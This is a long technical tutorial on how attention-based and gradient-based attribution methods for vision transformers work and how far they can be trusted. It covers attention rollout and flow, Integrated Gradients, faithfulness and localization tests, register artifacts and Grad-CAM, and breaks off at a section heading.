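# Attention-based and gradient-based attribution for vision transformers: how the methods work and how far they can be trusted

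## What it means to attribute a vision transformer's prediction to image regions

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares, turns each square into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of similar layers to predict what the image shows. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as an alternative to the convolutional networks that dominated computer vision at the time. The model's output doesn't include which parts of the image led to the prediction. Attribution methods try to recover some of this information by scoring each region for how much it mattered to the prediction, and people usually view the scores as a heatmap over the image. But "mattered" has several meanings, and two methods that use different ones can produce quite different heatmaps for the same prediction. Understanding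 how these meanings differ requires knowing roughly how the model gets from pixels to a prediction.

### From pixels to a score

ViT-B/16, the "Base" model of the original paper, has 86 million parameters and uses patches 16 pixels wide. It divides a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches (in general, an image of H by W pixels with patches of width P gives HW/P² patches). Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 color values. The model multiplies these by a learned matrix to get a vector, which in this model also happens to have 768 entries, and adds a learned vector for the patch's position. The result is a patch token. The model places one more vector, the class token (CLS), in front of the 196 patch tokens, so 197 tokens enter the first layer. The class token starts out the same for every image and doesn't represent any patch.

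Each of the 12 layers has two steps. In the attention step, tokens exchange information. In the other, a small two-layer network (the MLP) transforms each token on its own. The layer rescales the tokens before each step (layer normalization).

Attention runs in 12 parallel units per layer, the attention heads. Each head multiplies every token by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value, each with 768/12 = 64 entries. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key measures how well the two match. The head divides these products by √64 and applies the softmax, a function that turns a row of arbitrary numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

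A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d),  output = AV,  where d = 64.

The matrix A is the head's attention map, a 197 by 197 table. Row *i* gives the weight of each token's value vector in the head's output for token *i*. The CLS row is used most in practice, because its 196 patch entries can be placed back on the 14 by 14 grid and viewed as an image.

The layer then joins the outputs of the 12 heads, multiplies them by another learned matrix, and adds the result to the incoming tokens through a skip connection. The MLP also has a skip connection, so each token leaves the layer as its incoming value plus two updates. After layer 12, the classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit, from the class token alone. For ImageNet, the standard collection of labeled photographs, there are 1,000 logits, which a final softmax converts to probabilities. Attention is the only step that mixes tokens, so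 anything a patch contributes to the prediction must reach the class token through attention maps, either directly or by way of other patches.

An attention map only partly explains a prediction, because it records the mixing weights of one head in one layer. It doesn't show the size of the value vectors, and a large weight on a value vector close to zero has almost no effect. It also omits the skip connections and the MLPs. By the eighth layer, the token in position *j* has been taking in information from other positions for seven layers, so a high weight on that token is only loosely a high weight on patch *j*. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) made a similar objection about an older kind of language model with attention. They argued that attention alone gave an incomplete picture because information had other routes to the output.

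Each image also produces 144 of these maps, and they differ. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each head's weights reach on average. In the lowest layers, some heads already attend to most of the image while others attend only to nearby regions, and the average distance increases with depth. Any attention-based method therefore needs a rule for combining the maps.

### Flow, sensitivity and contribution

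Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) give the usual definition of attribution in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. For an input with N features and one chosen output of the network, an attribution is a list of N numbers, each meant as one feature's contribution to that output. These numbers form an attribution map when arranged in the shape of the image. The features can be pixels or patches, and summing the scores of a patch's pixels gives a score for the patch. The chosen output is normally the logit of a class. A probability is less specific to that class because it also changes whenever another class's logit changes.

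People read three different quantities off attribution maps. Flow is how much of a patch's information reached the class token. Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention maps of successive layers, is one way to estimate it. Sensitivity is how fast a class's logit would change if the patch changed slightly, and contribution is the part of the actual logit that the patch supplied. Unlike the other two, flow is not specific to a class. A patch may send plenty of information to the class token and still leave the logit for "dog" unchanged, or lower it.

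Sensitivity and contribution sound closer, but they can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. Ancona and colleagues use an example with two investments, x₁ and x₂, that determine the capital in ten years:

C = 1.05 x₁ + 10 x₂.

Suppose an investor puts $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂ and ends up with $115,000. An extra dollar in x₁ would add $1.05 and an extra dollar in x₂ would add $10, so the final capital is about ten times as sensitive to x₂. Yet x₁ supplied $105,000 of the total and x₂ only $10,000. Both rankings are correct. The sensitivities are useful for deciding where to put another dollar, but explaining where the $115,000 came from requires the contributions.

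Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, make the same distinction for images. A derivative measures how changes to the picture would make it more or less like a car. It doesn't identify what in the picture is already evidence for a car, which is what most people assume a heatmap shows.

### Three formulas with gradients

Write F(x) for the logit of the chosen class on image x, and xᵢ for one pixel value. A single backward pass through the network yields the derivative of F with respect to every pixel at once. The plain gradient map, often under the name "saliency", is the size of that derivative:

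Sᵢ = |∂F/∂xᵢ|.

This is pure sensitivity, and the absolute value throws away its direction, so evidence for the class and evidence against it look alike. Gradient times input keeps the sign and multiplies by the pixel itself:

Gᵢ = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ.

For the investments this gives exactly 105,000 and 10,000. This solves the problem for linear functions, but a vision transformer is far from linear, and its derivative at the actual image can badly misrepresent how the score came about. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the one-variable function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, so the plain gradient and gradient times input both give x no credit, although x alone raised the output from 0 to 1. The same can happen with a logit that has leveled off, when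 changing the pixels slightly would barely affect it but removing the pixels would change it a lot.

Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, looks at the whole climb. It needs a second image x′, the baseline, which stands for the absence of any signal; for object recognition they suggest a black image. The score of a pixel is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

To compute integrated gradients, one makes a series of images that fade in from the baseline to the photograph, averages the gradients at those images, and multiplies the average by the difference between the photograph and the baseline. In the one-variable example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 over half the path and 0 over the other half, so the average is ½. Multiplying by the difference between the input and the baseline, which is 2, gives 1. The scores of all pixels sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness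 or conservation. Relevance propagation, another family of methods, is designed to have a similar property. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of F(x) − F(x′), and they advise users to check this.

The choice of baseline affects the attribution map. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the common options: all zeros, the average of the data, a sample of training examples, or a blurred copy of the image. Because of the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), a pixel equal to its baseline always scores zero. With a black baseline, for example, the pure black pixels in a black cat's fur score zero however much the model relies on them. An all-zero baseline is black in raw pixel values, but software for these models commonly subtracts ImageNet's mean color from each pixel first, and after that step an all-zero input is a flat gray.

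Two attribution methods can produce scores with the same correct total but divide it differently among the inputs. For example, suppose the output is the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because it is the smaller number along the entire path. The Shapley-value method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could be switched on, gives each of them ½. Both sets of scores add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference between them is "somewhat subjective". Ancona and colleagues proved that, for Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and three related methods, the scores of every group of features add up to the drop in output from removing that group only when the model behaves linearly. One number per feature cannot represent how features act together.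 Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions and that authors should report theirs next to the heatmap. This seems right, and it also means that the maps need testing.

### Faithfulness, localization and class-specificity

*Faithfulness* is the property most users want. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper about language models, defines it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning, and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. No record of that reasoning exists to compare a heatmap with, so research on images uses a working definition in which a map is faithful to the degree that changing its high-scored regions would change the output.

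The removal test puts this into practice. Samek and colleagues proposed it in a general form, and Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, ran a version on ViT-B/16. They set the 196 patches to zero one at a time, starting with the highest score, and tracked how the model's performance fell. They then repeated the process starting with the lowest score. If the map is faithful, performance should fall steeply in the first run and slowly in the second. The test score is the difference between the areas under the two curves. For their own method, BiCAM, the areas on ImageNet were 0.55 and 0.17, a difference of 0.38. One weakness of the test is that a photograph full of blank squares is unlike the images the model was trained on.

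*Localization* is the degree to which the map falls on the object as people have outlined it. The common test is the pointing game from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016), where the score is the share of maps whose highest point lies on the annotated object. The game can be very easy. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) used rectangles around the objects in 1,000 ImageNet pictures, and these covered 59% of the image on average, so a random point scores about 0.6. Its stricter variant measures the share of the map's total score inside the object's exact outline, where a random map gets 0.18. In a test on video, *READ* (2026) included a control map that used no model and always pointed to the center of the frame. This map also scored well, because people tend to film things in the middle.

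A method is *class-specific* if its map for an image changes with the class being explained. Attention maps are not class-specific, because the attention formula contains no class. Gradients depend on the class through F, but that alone does not guarantee that their maps separate classes cleanly. The standard illustration is a picture with an elephant and a zebra. In Zhang and colleagues' example from a convolutional network, the basic map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra, and they had to subtract a map for "non-elephant" to remove it. Su and Luo show that, on a similar scene, BiCAM scores the elephant positive and the zebra negative for the class "tusker", and does the reverse for "zebra".

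### A watermark on the horse pictures

A good map need not lie on the object, because the model may rely on something else in the image. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers for the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, a neural network and an older statistical model that used Fisher vectors (summaries of local image features). Both recognized horses well, but about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in a corner, and on those pictures the Fisher-vector model's heatmap was mostly on the tag.

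Cutting the tag out of the picture greatly weakened the Fisher-vector model's "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the model's prediction from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag barely affected the prediction of the neural network, whose heatmap highlighted the horse and rider.

Now imagine one heatmap that covers the horse and another that covers the tag. For the Fisher-vector model, the map on the horse wins the pointing game and is unfaithful, while the map on the tag loses the game and is faithful. For the neural network it is the other way around. The picture is the same in both cases and so is the outline of the horse, so no amount of comparing maps with outlines could tell us which map belongs to which model. Editing the picture could. (The neural network had a bad habit of its own, as it turned out. For "aeroplane" it relied partly on the padding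 at the image borders, which in those pictures was mostly plain blue.)

Newer models are vulnerable to this kind of shortcut too. *Mark My Words* (2023) examined 20 networks trained on ImageNet and found that, in some of them, up to 285 of the 1,000 classes were susceptible to Chinese-character watermarks. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that overlaid text lowered the accuracy of classifiers built on the image encoders CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP, though the experimenters had deliberately trained those classifiers to be sensitive to watermarks.

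Localization can improve without a consistent gain in faithfulness. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) tested this on brain scans with a convolutional network, adding a training objective that rewards heatmaps for staying consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. The pointing-game score, which measures localization, rose from 27% to 36%. Of three faithfulness tests that remove or restore image regions, one improved (0.73 to 0.78), one got worse (0.36 to 0.41, where lower is better) and one stayed at 0.57. The study used one dataset and one random seed, so the small differences are weak evidence. The results for pituitary tumors are more telling. Both versions of the model classified over 94% of these tumors correctly, yet the heatmap's peak fell inside the tumor in fewer than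 13% of the scans. The heatmap may be wrong, but the model may also have relied on areas outside the tumor, since earlier work on the same dataset had shown that those areas can predict tumor type.

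## Attention rollout: multiplying attention maps across layers

The simplest heatmap for a vision transformer is the average of the class token's rows from the last layer's 12 attention maps, viewed as an image. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) call this average an attention map in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, and another common name is raw attention.

Raw attention requires no extra computation, since the model already computes these weights. But it ignores the mixing in the 11 layers below, and according to *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* (2023), it is unclear whether a token this deep in the network still represents its original position. Attention rollout is an attempt to trace the weights back to the original patches. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced it for text, but it needs only attention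 maps, so it works unchanged on image patches.

### How rollout works

Rollout begins by averaging the attention maps of all the heads in a layer, which leaves one table per layer. Call it W. It then has to account for the skip connection. If V stands for all the tokens stacked together, Abnar and Zuidema write the layer as

V_next = V + WV = (W + I)V,

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The rows of W + I sum to 2. Halving them gives a table whose rows sum to 1 again:

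A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I.

The last step multiplies these tables together, from the top layer down to the bottom one:

R = A₁₂ · A₁₁ · … · A₁.

The class token's row of R, without the entry for the class token itself, is the heatmap.

Multiplying the attention maps makes sense if each weight is the proportion of a token's information that came from another token. The product of the weights along a path from the class token in the last layer down to an input patch is then the share of information carried by that path. Adding the shares for all paths to the same patch gives the patch's total share. ViT-B/16 has 197¹¹ paths to each patch, more than 10²⁵, and the matrix product adds them up without listing them.

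Rollout can be computed by hand for a model with two layers and three tokens (CLS, P1 and P2). Suppose that, after averaging over heads, the rows in layer 1 are (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) for CLS, (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) for P1 and (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) for P2. In layer 2 only the CLS row matters, and it is (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), so the raw attention from CLS to P2 in that layer is three times the attention to P1.

Adding the identity and halving turns the layer 1 rows into (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.35, 0.6). The CLS row in layer 2 becomes (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Each patch can now reach the class token by three paths, one through each token in the middle:

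| Token in the middle | Its weight in layer 2 | Its layer 1 weight on P1 | Path from P1 | Its layer 1 weight on P2 | Path from P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| P1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| P2 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.105 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Total | | | **0.375** | | **0.245** |

The remaining 0.38 goes to the class token's own starting vector, which is the same for every image. Rollout ranks P1 above P2, although raw attention ranked P2 higher. The order flips because P2 attended mostly to P1 in layer 1, so a good part of what the class token receives from P2 in layer 2 originally came from P1.

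### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which uses the same tables but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. A standard maximum-flow algorithm computes the most that could flow between the class token at the top and a given patch at the bottom, if no pipe carries more than its capacity and everything that enters a joint also leaves it. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the path.

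In the example, P1 gets 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.7 and P2 gets 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.45, so the order is the same as with rollout. These numbers don't have to sum to 1, because the algorithm starts with empty pipes for each patch. In deeper networks the paths share pipes, so simply adding them up no longer works.

Attention flow takes much more computation than rollout. With d layers and n tokens, computation grows as d·n² for rollout and as the square of that, d²·n⁴, for flow. For ViT-B/16, these expressions are about 466,000 and 217 billion. *AtMan* (2023), a paper on explaining large generative models, rules out attention flow for them as too computationally intense.

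To check both methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained a small six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the answer depends on "key". They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and ranked the words by how much this changed the probability of the correct answer. They then compared this ranking with the rankings from raw attention, rollout and flow. Raw attention in the last layer scored 0.29, rollout 0.71 and flow 0.70, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

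This support is limited to a small model and a narrow grammar task. With gradients instead of placeholders as the standard, the three scores were 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61. On DistilBERT, a larger pretrained language model tested on the sentiment of film reviews, the same comparison with gradients gave 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14. Rollout still scored higher than raw attention, but both agreed only weakly with the gradients.

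### What the formula leaves out

Abnar and Zuidema warn that their methods involve "many simplifying assumptions". The equation V + WV contains several of them. It omits each head's value matrix and the output matrix that follows the heads, as if the heads passed the tokens along unchanged.

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose that in layer 1 of the example, P1's value vector is a tenth as long as the others. Attention then picks up a tenth as much from P1, and accounting for this would lower P1's share from 0.375 to about 0.08, below P2's 0.245. Rollout would still give P1 a share of 0.375, because the attention weights are the same.

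Rollout also assumes that the skip connection and attention contribute equally to each layer. The two vectors that a layer adds together can have very different lengths, and rollout doesn't measure them. If the skip connection accounted for 80% of each layer in the example, P1 and P2 would get nearly equal scores, 0.156 and 0.135. Without any skip connection, they would get 0.70 and 0.18.

Averaging the heads treats them as equally important. The layer 2 row (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) could be the average of one head with (0.2, 0, 0.8) and another with (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). If the output matrix nearly cancels the first head's output, the class token draws on P1 and P2 about equally, but the average gives P2 three times as much weight as P1.

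Rollout leaves out the MLPs. Omitting them is partly reasonable because they don't move information between positions, but they can amplify or erase the information a token carries. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) correctly criticizes rollout for ignoring the nonlinear functions inside the MLPs. It also says that rollout ignores skip connections, but the original formula does represent them, though crudely, with the identity matrix.

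Finally, rollout can't produce a negative score, because softmax weights are positive and the identity matrix contains only zeros and ones. A patch that lowers the logit for "dog" still gets a positive score. If two patches have opposite value vectors and equal weights, their contributions cancel in the model, but rollout counts both in full in the heatmap.

One reasonable response is to claim less for the method. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses terms like "influence" and "information flow" only for what the rollout matrix encodes, not for exactly how the model's hidden states evolve.

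Even if all these assumptions hold, the rollout map is not specific to any class, because the attention maps aren't either and the formula for R adds only the identity matrix to them. The classifier's weights are applied only after the last layer, so the map is the same for "elephant" and "zebra", and it would not change if the classifier were replaced with one trained for a different task. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) describes rollout as estimating what each token contributes to the class token "regardless of which class logit is highest". One way to make the map class-specific is to weight the attention maps by the gradient of a chosen logit.

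Rollout also needs the same tokens in every layer. Swin, a vision transformer, merges neighboring patches as it goes and has no class token, so it doesn't fit the formula. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* omits rollout for Swin.

### Is attention an explanation at all?

All of this assumes that attention weights explain something when combined properly. Language researchers debated that assumption in 2019, but neither side tested a transformer or an image model. Both sides mainly studied LSTMs, text models that process a sentence word by word and produce one vector per word. A single attention layer then averages these vectors, and a classifier uses the average as its input.

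Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in the output after deleting the word. On film reviews, the rank correlation of attention weights was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with deletion. Gradients and deletion usually agreed much better with each other. In a simpler model that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients rose to about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspected that the correlations were low because attention weights apply to vectors that already mix many words but are read as weights on single words. Rollout tries to fix the same problem in transformers.

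Next they shuffled the attention weights of each text 100 times while keeping everything else in the model fixed. In many cases the prediction barely changed, even when the original weights had been concentrated on a few words. But shuffling changed the prediction a lot in some cases, such as for patients with diabetes, whose hospital notes tend to contain a few telltale words.

Jain and Wallace also searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while leaving the prediction nearly unchanged. For one negative film review, the original attention was on the word "waste". The search found weights that were mostly on "was", and the model's output was 0.01 with either set. They argued that the two words can't both be the main reason for the prediction, so a heatmap of either is misleading.

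*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) found Jain and Wallace's correlations convincing, but not their argument from alternative attention weights. The trained model never produced those weights. Jain and Wallace set them by hand, separately for each text. A film review has 179 words on average and the output is a single number, so it would be surprising if no other set of weights gave the same output. Finding a second explanation also doesn't make the first one false.

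They ran four experiments of their own. In the simplest, they trained the model with equal weights on all words. On the two news datasets, the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell only slightly, from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. If a model doesn't need attention for a task, we can't learn anything about attention in general by shuffling its weights. On the diabetes notes, where attention did help, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

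They then retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. Attention varied little for short film-review sentences but a lot for patients without diabetes, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for this group are weaker evidence than they seem.

The third experiment tested whether the attention weights are useful outside the model that learned them. Wiegreffe and Pinter built a network that processes each word in isolation and gave it fixed attention weights. With the LSTM's weights, it scored 0.753 on the diabetes dataset, compared with 0.699 when it learned its own weights and 0.404 with equal weights. So the LSTM's weights contain information about which words matter.

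For the last experiment, they trained a complete second model to copy the first one's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. This is a fairer version of Jain and Wallace's search, because one set of parameters has to work for every text. It succeeded, though the attention usually couldn't move as far before the predictions suffered. But when the word-by-word network used the second model's weights, its score on long film reviews was only 0.700, compared with 0.905 for the originals. (Anemia was an exception, with 0.932 against 0.931.)

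Later work found more limits to this kind of attack. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) couldn't get the second model to produce different attention on question answering and inference tasks. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) found that different attention was harder to produce when the model also learned to fill in missing words.

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and they agree that their results should worry anyone looking for a single faithful explanation. I think the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both show that different attention can accompany the same prediction, but they differ on how much this counts against the attention the model learned.

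The numbers don't transfer to vision transformers. An LSTM of this kind has one attention layer near the end, so researchers can change its weights without affecting anything before it. In a vision transformer, changing the attention weights in layer 3 also changes the tokens and attention maps in every later layer. Some of the best evidence about attention in these models came instead from strange bright spots that researchers noticed in the heatmaps.

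### Bright spots in the background

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) reports the spots in DeiT-III, which learns from labels, OpenCLIP, which learns from captions, and DINOv2, which learns from images alone. The last layer's attention was concentrated on a few isolated patches, often in plain background such as a wall or sky. In the largest DINOv2 model, the tokens at these positions made up about 2% of all tokens and had a norm (vector length) roughly ten times that of the others. These high-norm tokens appeared around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training.

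To find out what these tokens contain, Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single tokens. The linear models predicted a patch's position in the image correctly 42% of the time from ordinary tokens, but only 23% from high-norm tokens. High-norm tokens were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels, but better for classifying the whole image. On ImageNet, classification accuracy was 69% from high-norm tokens and 66% from ordinary ones, while on a dataset of aircraft types it was 79% and 17%. Darcet and colleagues think that the vision transformer learns to recognize patches that contain little useful information, discards their content, and uses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

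If this is right, a bright spot on a patch of sky correctly shows that the class token draws information from that position, but it is misleading about the image because that information has little to do with the sky. Rollout can't properly correct for this. It traces the weight on the patch's token back through the earlier layers, but using a halved identity matrix at each layer amounts to assuming that the token has kept half of its old content.

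Darcet and colleagues gave the model somewhere else to store information by adding a few extra learned tokens, called registers, which take part in attention like the class token and are discarded at the end. After training with registers, the high-norm patch tokens were gone and the attention maps looked much smoother. A method that finds objects from a model's features located them correctly in 55% of the photographs in one dataset when it used DINOv2 with registers, up from 35% without them. With OpenCLIP, the result got slightly worse, falling from 39% to 37%.

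Retraining a large model is expensive, and Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found a way to avoid it in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*. In a base-size OpenCLIP model, they traced the high norms to the MLP in layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active at the affected positions. These neurons determine where the bright spots appear. By copying each neuron's highest activation to chosen positions and setting its activation to zero everywhere else, Jiang and colleagues could move the spots around the image, even into the shape of a heart.

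They added one empty token to the input and moved the activations there. The spots disappeared from the image, and the model's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3%. Switching the neurons off instead lowered accuracy by about 20%, so the model does need whatever it stores there. In another experiment, they moved the spots onto misleading text placed in the picture to fool a CLIP model. The attack's success rate dropped from 50.5% to 7.5%, which is good evidence that a patch loses its own content when its token holds these activations.

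As in the argument about text models, the heatmap changes a lot while accuracy changes little, though here the experimenters changed the computation behind the attention and not just the weights. It is hard to conclude that the model relied on the wall before the edit and on the dog after it.

Cleaner maps also don't always score better. Jiang and colleagues derived object outlines from last-layer attention and measured their overlap with outlines drawn by people. Their extra token raised the overlap from 34.7% to 40.0% for OpenCLIP, but only from 38.3% to 38.9% for DINOv2. The version of DINOv2 trained with registers scored 33.9%, lower than the original with its bright spots, although it labeled more pixels correctly. These scores all measure localization, so they don't show whether the maps became more faithful.

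Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers*, use an intermediate approach, a short extra round of training on unlabeled images. They noticed that when a picture is shifted, the artifacts don't shift along with it, so realigning the model's features from many shifted and flipped copies and averaging them removes most of the artifacts. They then train a copy of the model, with registers added, to produce these clean features directly.

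The original account may not hold generally. Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the experiments on more models and confirmed the main results for the largest DINOv2. But in the next size down, they found a bright spot in the attention map at a token whose norm was normal. They also found high-norm tokens in small models, although Darcet and colleagues had seen none in small DINOv2 models. Baxevanakis and colleagues consider the underlying cause an open question. Chen and colleagues report artifact tokens with unusually low norms. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that the extra-token method had to be applied twice to SigLIP2, a newer image encoder, because new outliers appeared after the first application.

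Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that high norms are only a symptom. They found that the patch whose final token was most similar to the class token lay on the object in 42.7% of images for an ordinary vision transformer and 41.5% for one with registers, compared with 68.4% for a convolutional network. They think the model spreads information about the object into the background from early in training, because background patches are plentiful and image-level labels do nothing to discourage it.

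In a test close to a removal test, they also found that hiding the top-scoring half of the patches barely affected accuracy on ImageNet and sometimes improved it, while hiding the lowest-scoring 70% lowered it by up to 60%. Used as an attribution map, this similarity score would therefore rank patches in nearly the reverse order of their importance. The result isn't direct evidence against rollout, because similarity isn't attention, but it does show how different a patch token at the end of the network can be from the patch it started as.

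### Filtering the noise

Unlike registers, the RFEM method in *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) cleans up the heatmap without changing the model. The paper argues that averaging the heads blurs rollout, because heads with flat, uninformative maps dilute the ones with a clear pattern. RFEM therefore runs rollout separately for each head number, multiplying the maps of head 1 across all layers, then those of head 2, and so on. In each resulting map, it sets every value below the mean plus K standard deviations to 0 and the rest to 1. The final map is a weighted sum of these binary maps, where each head's weight is its highest value before filtering.

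Keeping the heads apart is also a problem, because the model mixes the outputs of all heads between layers, so head 3 in one layer has no special connection to head 3 in the next. Abnar and Zuidema had pointed out that any analysis of single heads needs to account for this mixing, but RFEM doesn't.

The filter brought the maps closer to where people look. On photographs of Mexican buildings with eye-tracking data, the correlation with human gaze was 0.45 for RFEM and 0.41 for rollout. On SALICON, a dataset of more crowded scenes, it was 0.60 for RFEM and 0.55 for rollout. The gains in faithfulness were smaller. When Ayyar and colleagues deleted pixels in order of their scores, the area under the curve of the model's confidence (lower is better) fell from 0.345 to 0.323 on the buildings and from 0.324 to 0.323 on SALICON. Agreement with human gaze is a form of plausibility, which can be weak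 evidence about how the model works, as the watermark on the horse pictures showed.

RFEM is fast, taking 0.012 seconds per image compared with 0.011 for rollout. But like rollout, it produces the same map for every class, so Ayyar and colleagues also offer a version that uses gradients. RFEM may not remove bright spots in the background either, because its filter keeps rare, high values, which include those spots.

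## Grad-CAM applied to vision transformers

Rollout gives the same map for "elephant" and "zebra", so explaining why a model chose one of them requires a method that takes the class into account. The most familiar is Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which was designed for convolutional networks four years before the vision transformer appeared. Its formula is two lines long, but applying it to a transformer requires several choices that the formula doesn't cover.

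### The original method

A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of grids called channels. Each channel responds to some visual pattern, such as fur or a wheel, and each cell of its grid corresponds to a region of the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the last convolutional layer because they expect its channels to respond to class-specific patterns like object parts, and because the fully connected layers after it don't preserve position.

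Write Zₚₖ for the value of channel *k* at position *p*, N for the number of positions and F for the logit of the chosen class. Grad-CAM first gives each channel a weight, the average of the gradient over all positions:

wₖ = (1/N) · Σₚ ∂F/∂Zₚₖ.

It then adds up the weighted channels at each position and keeps the positive part:

Lₚ = ReLU(Σₖ wₖ Zₚₖ).

A channel's weight is large if strengthening the channel slightly at every position would raise the logit a lot. Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to keep only regions that support the class. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted other objects too. But the ReLU also makes a region that counts against "dog" look the same as one that has no effect.

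The justification for averaging the gradient comes from CAM, an older method that Grad-CAM generalizes. CAM applies to networks that average each channel over all positions and feed the averages to a linear classifier. In such a network the gradient for a channel is the same at every position, so averaging it loses nothing, and the map before the ReLU adds up to the logit, apart from a constant. In other networks the gradient varies with position, so the average is an approximation. The approximation worked reasonably well on the convolutional network VGG-16, where the localization error on ImageNet was 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for plain gradients.

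### What to use as the feature map

*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six sets of numbers in a transformer layer that could replace the channels. The table gives their sizes in ViT-B/16. Its last column shows whether the logit depends on the patch-token rows in layer 12.

| Candidate | Size in one layer | Do the patch rows in layer 12 affect the logit? |
|---|---|---|
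| Tokens after the first layer normalization | 197 × 768 | Yes |
| Attention maps | 12 tables of 197 × 197 | No |
| Outputs of the heads | 12 tables of 197 × 64 | No |
| Tokens after the second layer normalization | 197 × 768 | No |
| Output of the MLP | 197 × 768 | No |
| Output of the whole layer, after the skip connection | 197 × 768 | No |

For the four candidates with 768 columns, each column acts as a channel and each patch as a position. The last candidate is the residual stream, the running sum that the skip connections carry from layer to layer. For attention maps, a common approach is to treat each head as a channel and use only its CLS row, which has one entry per patch.

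Wall and colleagues say that the tokens after the first normalization contain no information about other patches, because attention comes later in the layer. This is true only in layer 1. By layer 12, the tokens have already been through 11 attention steps.

The next choice is which gradients to use for the weights. One option is to follow the original formula and average the gradients over the 196 patches. The other is to use the gradient at the class token alone and apply the resulting weights to the patches, which assumes that a feature means the same thing in a patch token as in the class token.

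An implementation must also specify whether to apply the ReLU before or after summing over heads, because the order can change which patch scores higher. Suppose two heads give one patch scores of 3 and −2, and another patch 2 and 0. Summing first gives totals of 1 and 2, so the second patch scores higher. Applying the ReLU to each head first gives totals of 3 and 2, so the first patch scores higher.

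The software restores the grid by dropping the class token, arranging the other 196 scores row by row in a 14 by 14 square, and enlarging the square to the size of the photograph. DeiT, a variant with a second extra token, requires dropping both. The software usually also rescales the values so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. This removes all information about magnitude, so the heatmap for a class with almost no support can look as vivid as the one for the predicted class.

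### Why the last layer can come out blank

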